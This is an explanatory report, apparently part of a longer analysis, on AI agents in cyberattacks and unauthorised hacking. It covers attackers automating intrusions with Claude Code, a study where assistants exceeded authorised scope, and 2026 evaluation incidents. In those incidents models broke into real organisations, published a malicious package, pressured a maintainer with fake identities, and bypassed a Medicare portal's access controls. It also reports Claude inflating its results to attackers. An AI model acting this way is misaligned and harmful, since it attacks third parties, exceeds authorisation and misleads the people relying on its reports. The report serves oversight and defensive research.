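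People chose the targets, and Claude Code carried out the reconnaissance almost without guidance. It worked on several targets at once and catalogued hundreds of services. In one successful intrusion, it mapped the victim's network across several ranges of IP addresses and identified databases and other valuable systems. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, including network scanners, which it connected to Claude through MCP. The Kali Linux demonstration used a similar setup, but on a machine whose owners invite scans.

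Claude then found and exploited vulnerabilities, tested stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The human operators approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to exploitation. In one example, Claude worked on an intrusion for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At its peak, the group carried out several operations per second, faster than any human could type. This speed is good evidence of heavy automation but weaker evidence for the percentage. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so it may have missed work that the attackers did by hand or with other software. Anthropic also named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as the attackers' IP addresses, that other security teams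 could search for in their logs. Outsiders therefore have to take both the estimate and the attribution largely on trust.

Claude also exaggerated its results, claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presenting publicly available information as critical discoveries. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

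The group evaded Claude's safeguards for long enough to launch the campaign. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The company spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them, and it later improved its cyber classifiers. Claude should have refused but didn't, and Anthropic caught the group only through its activity over time. This supports Linder and colleagues' point that a provider can't rely on judging each request separately.

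### Later misuse of Claude

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same way of working in every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time Anthropic published technical indicators for several of the groups.

One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. If a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it.

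A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates automated its reconnaissance in a loop. Its software searched a database of internet-connected systems, probed the systems it found, checked them for known vulnerabilities and used the findings to choose the next targets. The group targeted about 50 organisations. If a provider had blocked only the scans, the group could still have searched the database.

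Some attackers' activity also resembled legitimate security work. A Russian-speaking criminal kept a scope file for each victim, much as a penetration tester does for each client. Another criminal, whom Anthropic connects with the extortion group ShinyHunters, claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, a record of paid bug reports is weak evidence of good intentions.

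Attackers can also get around identity checks by using stolen accounts. An activist who attacked European political parties and media organisations used only stolen API keys for a month, so the traffic appeared to come from the keys' real owners. Anthropic requires vetted customers to replace their keys every week, which would limit the use of any one key, but this attacker rotated among several.

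Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, and says the models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful work. That may be right, but the finding is weak evidence for it, because the public had access to Fable for only a small part of the period and access to Mythos was restricted throughout.

### A controlled test of scope

The best evidence on assistants that exceed their users' authorisation comes from an experiment in *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 40 people with penetration testing experience and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by level of experience. One person in each pair was randomly chosen to have access to an assistant. The assistant was Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model, instead of an Anthropic model.

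Each participant had eight hours to test a separate copy of the same simulated company network. They received a starting address and a statement of the authorised scope, but no map of the network. The researchers used screen recordings and the assistant's logs to count actions against targets outside the scope.

| Result | With an assistant | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who went out of scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
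| Total out-of-scope actions | 505 | 8 |
| Median per participant | 5.5 | 0 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Participants with findings on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Four participants account for 87% of the 505 actions. Even without those four and their partners, 11 of 16 assisted participants went out of scope, compared with 2 of 16 others. The total understates how many addresses the participants and their assistants probed, because the researchers counted a scan of a whole subnet (a block of related addresses) as one action.

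Assisted participants got further into the network, so they had more chances to come across forbidden machines, which may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. When the researchers ran the same assistant without a human, it made 73 out-of-scope attempts even though it never got into the internal network.

In one of the violations recorded in the logs, a participant asked the assistant to test the connection to two authorised subnets. The assistant discovered a third, which was out of scope, and tested that too without being told to.

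In another session, the assistant suggested an out-of-scope network as a possible next target, and the participant selected it. The assistant later recognised that the network wasn't in the original scope, but kept going because it treated the participant's choice as permission.

The participant shares the blame for this. Only the client can extend its permission, so a hired tester can't do it by choosing from a menu. An approval prompt would not have helped, since the tester had in effect already said yes. Software that checked the address against the client's list would have stopped the test. Yu and colleagues recommend such checks, along with limits on the network itself.

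Instructions sometimes worked. When one participant prohibited specific targets that the assistant had proposed, the assistant left them alone. In another session, the assistant refused to test networks outside the scope, but out-of-scope actions occurred later in that session.

The experiment provides little evidence about refusals by Claude or ChatGPT. The researchers chose DeepSeek's model partly because it supports authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions, and a stricter model might have stopped more often. They also tested only one model on one network.

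Yu and colleagues' separate survey of 167 people with testing experience is consistent with this. Of the 60 who mainly give the model a goal and let it plan and carry out the steps, 43.3% listed straying beyond the scope or safety limits among their most frequent problems, compared with 5.6% to 25.9% in the groups that delegate less. The respondents were volunteers, and nearly all answered from addresses in mainland China.

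### Three incidents in 2026

Yu and colleagues kept their test network isolated, so the violations harmed nobody. In 2026, Anthropic, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Australian government each disclosed cases of agents acting on real systems.

| | Claude evaluations | AISI test | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | 30 July | 4 August | Late September |
| Safeguards | Classifiers and misuse monitoring off, safety training kept | Providers' cyber classifiers off | Unclear |
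| Task | Find hidden data in a simulated network | Solve a challenge in a simulated network | Unclear |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Enough to reach a public website |
| Known harm | Break-ins at real organisations | None found | Access to non-public files |
| Response | Testing paused, isolation and monitoring tightened | Tighter network controls, live monitoring | Forensic investigation |

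### Claude's break-ins during evaluations

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched records from 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, using only basic techniques in at least two cases.

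All three were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The security company Irregular supplied the environment for the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

An internal research model couldn't reach its practice target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 other targets on the internet. It broke into one company's application, later concluded that the company was real, and stopped. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

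Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

The scan of 9,000 targets is the case closest to an unauthorised port scan. Nobody had asked the model to scan the internet, so it had no suspicious request to refuse. The order to attack was legitimate within the exercise, but the model carried it out on systems outside the exercise.

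Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had been told that everything was simulated. It partly retracted this in a later, much more detailed assessment, concluding that the models had shown biased reasoning by discounting evidence that the targets were real, and had acted recklessly. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, and that an early version of Opus 4.6 had been involved in a fourth incident in January.

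The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident in isolation, and the copies rated 79% of the results as likely signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly reached that conclusion at about 1% of its steps.

When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident, the research model usually continued the attack, which makes its earlier decision to stop look less reassuring.

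In another experiment, Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. It never stopped without a reminder.

The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions, and in a job that long, the model could lose track of a scope statement given at the start. However, these replays began with the model already in the middle of an attack, and it might follow the scope better in a fresh session.

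The incidents don't show that customers' models would have done the same. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them.

In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that models may behave differently in the real world.

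Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that it also paused some training for several weeks. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, outside testers must now normally use sandboxes with no internet connection, check them before each evaluation, and monitor the model continuously. Prompts must list permitted and prohibited targets.

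Anthropic also wants testers to tell a model that it *should not* access the internet, rather than that it *cannot*, because a prohibition still applies if the model finds a connection. A model that has been told it has no connection may conclude that any connection it finds is fake.

### The AI Security Institute's August disclosure

Some of the same behaviour appeared in a test where internet access was intentional. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted challenges in simulated networks. AISI had connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the providers' cyber classifiers. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online.

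In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

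The challenge was difficult, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the scope. This doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Preventing any of this would have required checking the individual actions. Screening the original request would not have worked, because the task AISI set was legitimate and did not call for deceiving anyone.

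AISI's sandbox isolated the agents from the institute's other systems, as intended, but it did not protect other people's systems on the internet. Those systems are similarly exposed to any agent with unrestricted outbound access, including a coding agent on a tester's laptop.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems and shut down the runs within an hour. But the alert came from general security monitoring, and the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July. The institute is now adding detailed network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. It also checks that tasks can be solved in the intended way. When it tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the models had no internet access.

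### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that the incident may also have compromised three other government systems.

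Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in September. He said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He also complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose it. Some of the delay may have been on the Australian side, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra.

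It is unclear what OpenAI had asked the agent to do or which safeguards were on, so the case is weak evidence about refusals. If the agent had no safeguards, as in the Anthropic and AISI tests, we can infer little about ordinary ChatGPT from the breach. If it had the usual safeguards, this would be the most worrying of the three incidents for customers.

Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that the agent bypassed the portal's access controls. An operator could reasonably put a public statistics site on a domain allowlist, but the list would allow an agent both to download a published table and to get around a block to reach an unpublished one. To prevent the second, the operator would also need to check what the agent does on permitted sites.

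Albanese ordered a forensic investigation. In November, Information Age reported that he considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

### Why the cases don't give a rate

Calculating a rate of misuse requires the number of incidents and the number of occasions on which one could have happened, and neither is public. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel ones. In a separate analysis of attackers' methods, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber violations between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample is larger but includes only people Anthropic caught. It also doesn't show how many people asked Claude for security help in that year, or how many attackers used other models.

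The evaluations have clearer totals. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But many of the other runs may have had no working internet connection, which would have left the model unable to attack a real system. The rate among runs with a working connection could be much higher.

That search also missed the January incident. Anthropic had full access to the records but didn't find the incident until August, about seven months later. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had already written to Anthropic to criticise a delay of roughly three months over the earliest incident known at the time. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

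AISI's figures are the closest to a usable rate. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The classifiers were also turned off, and some prompts contained errors. Yu and colleagues' experiment also gives a rate, 15 out of 20, but it applies only to the assistant and network they tested.

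Ordinary port scans are the incidents least likely to appear in these records. Administrators see scans from strangers all the time and rarely learn who or what sent them, whereas a company that finds its data stolen has a reason to investigate. An assistant that scanned one wrong address during an authorised test might leave no trace except in the tester's logs.
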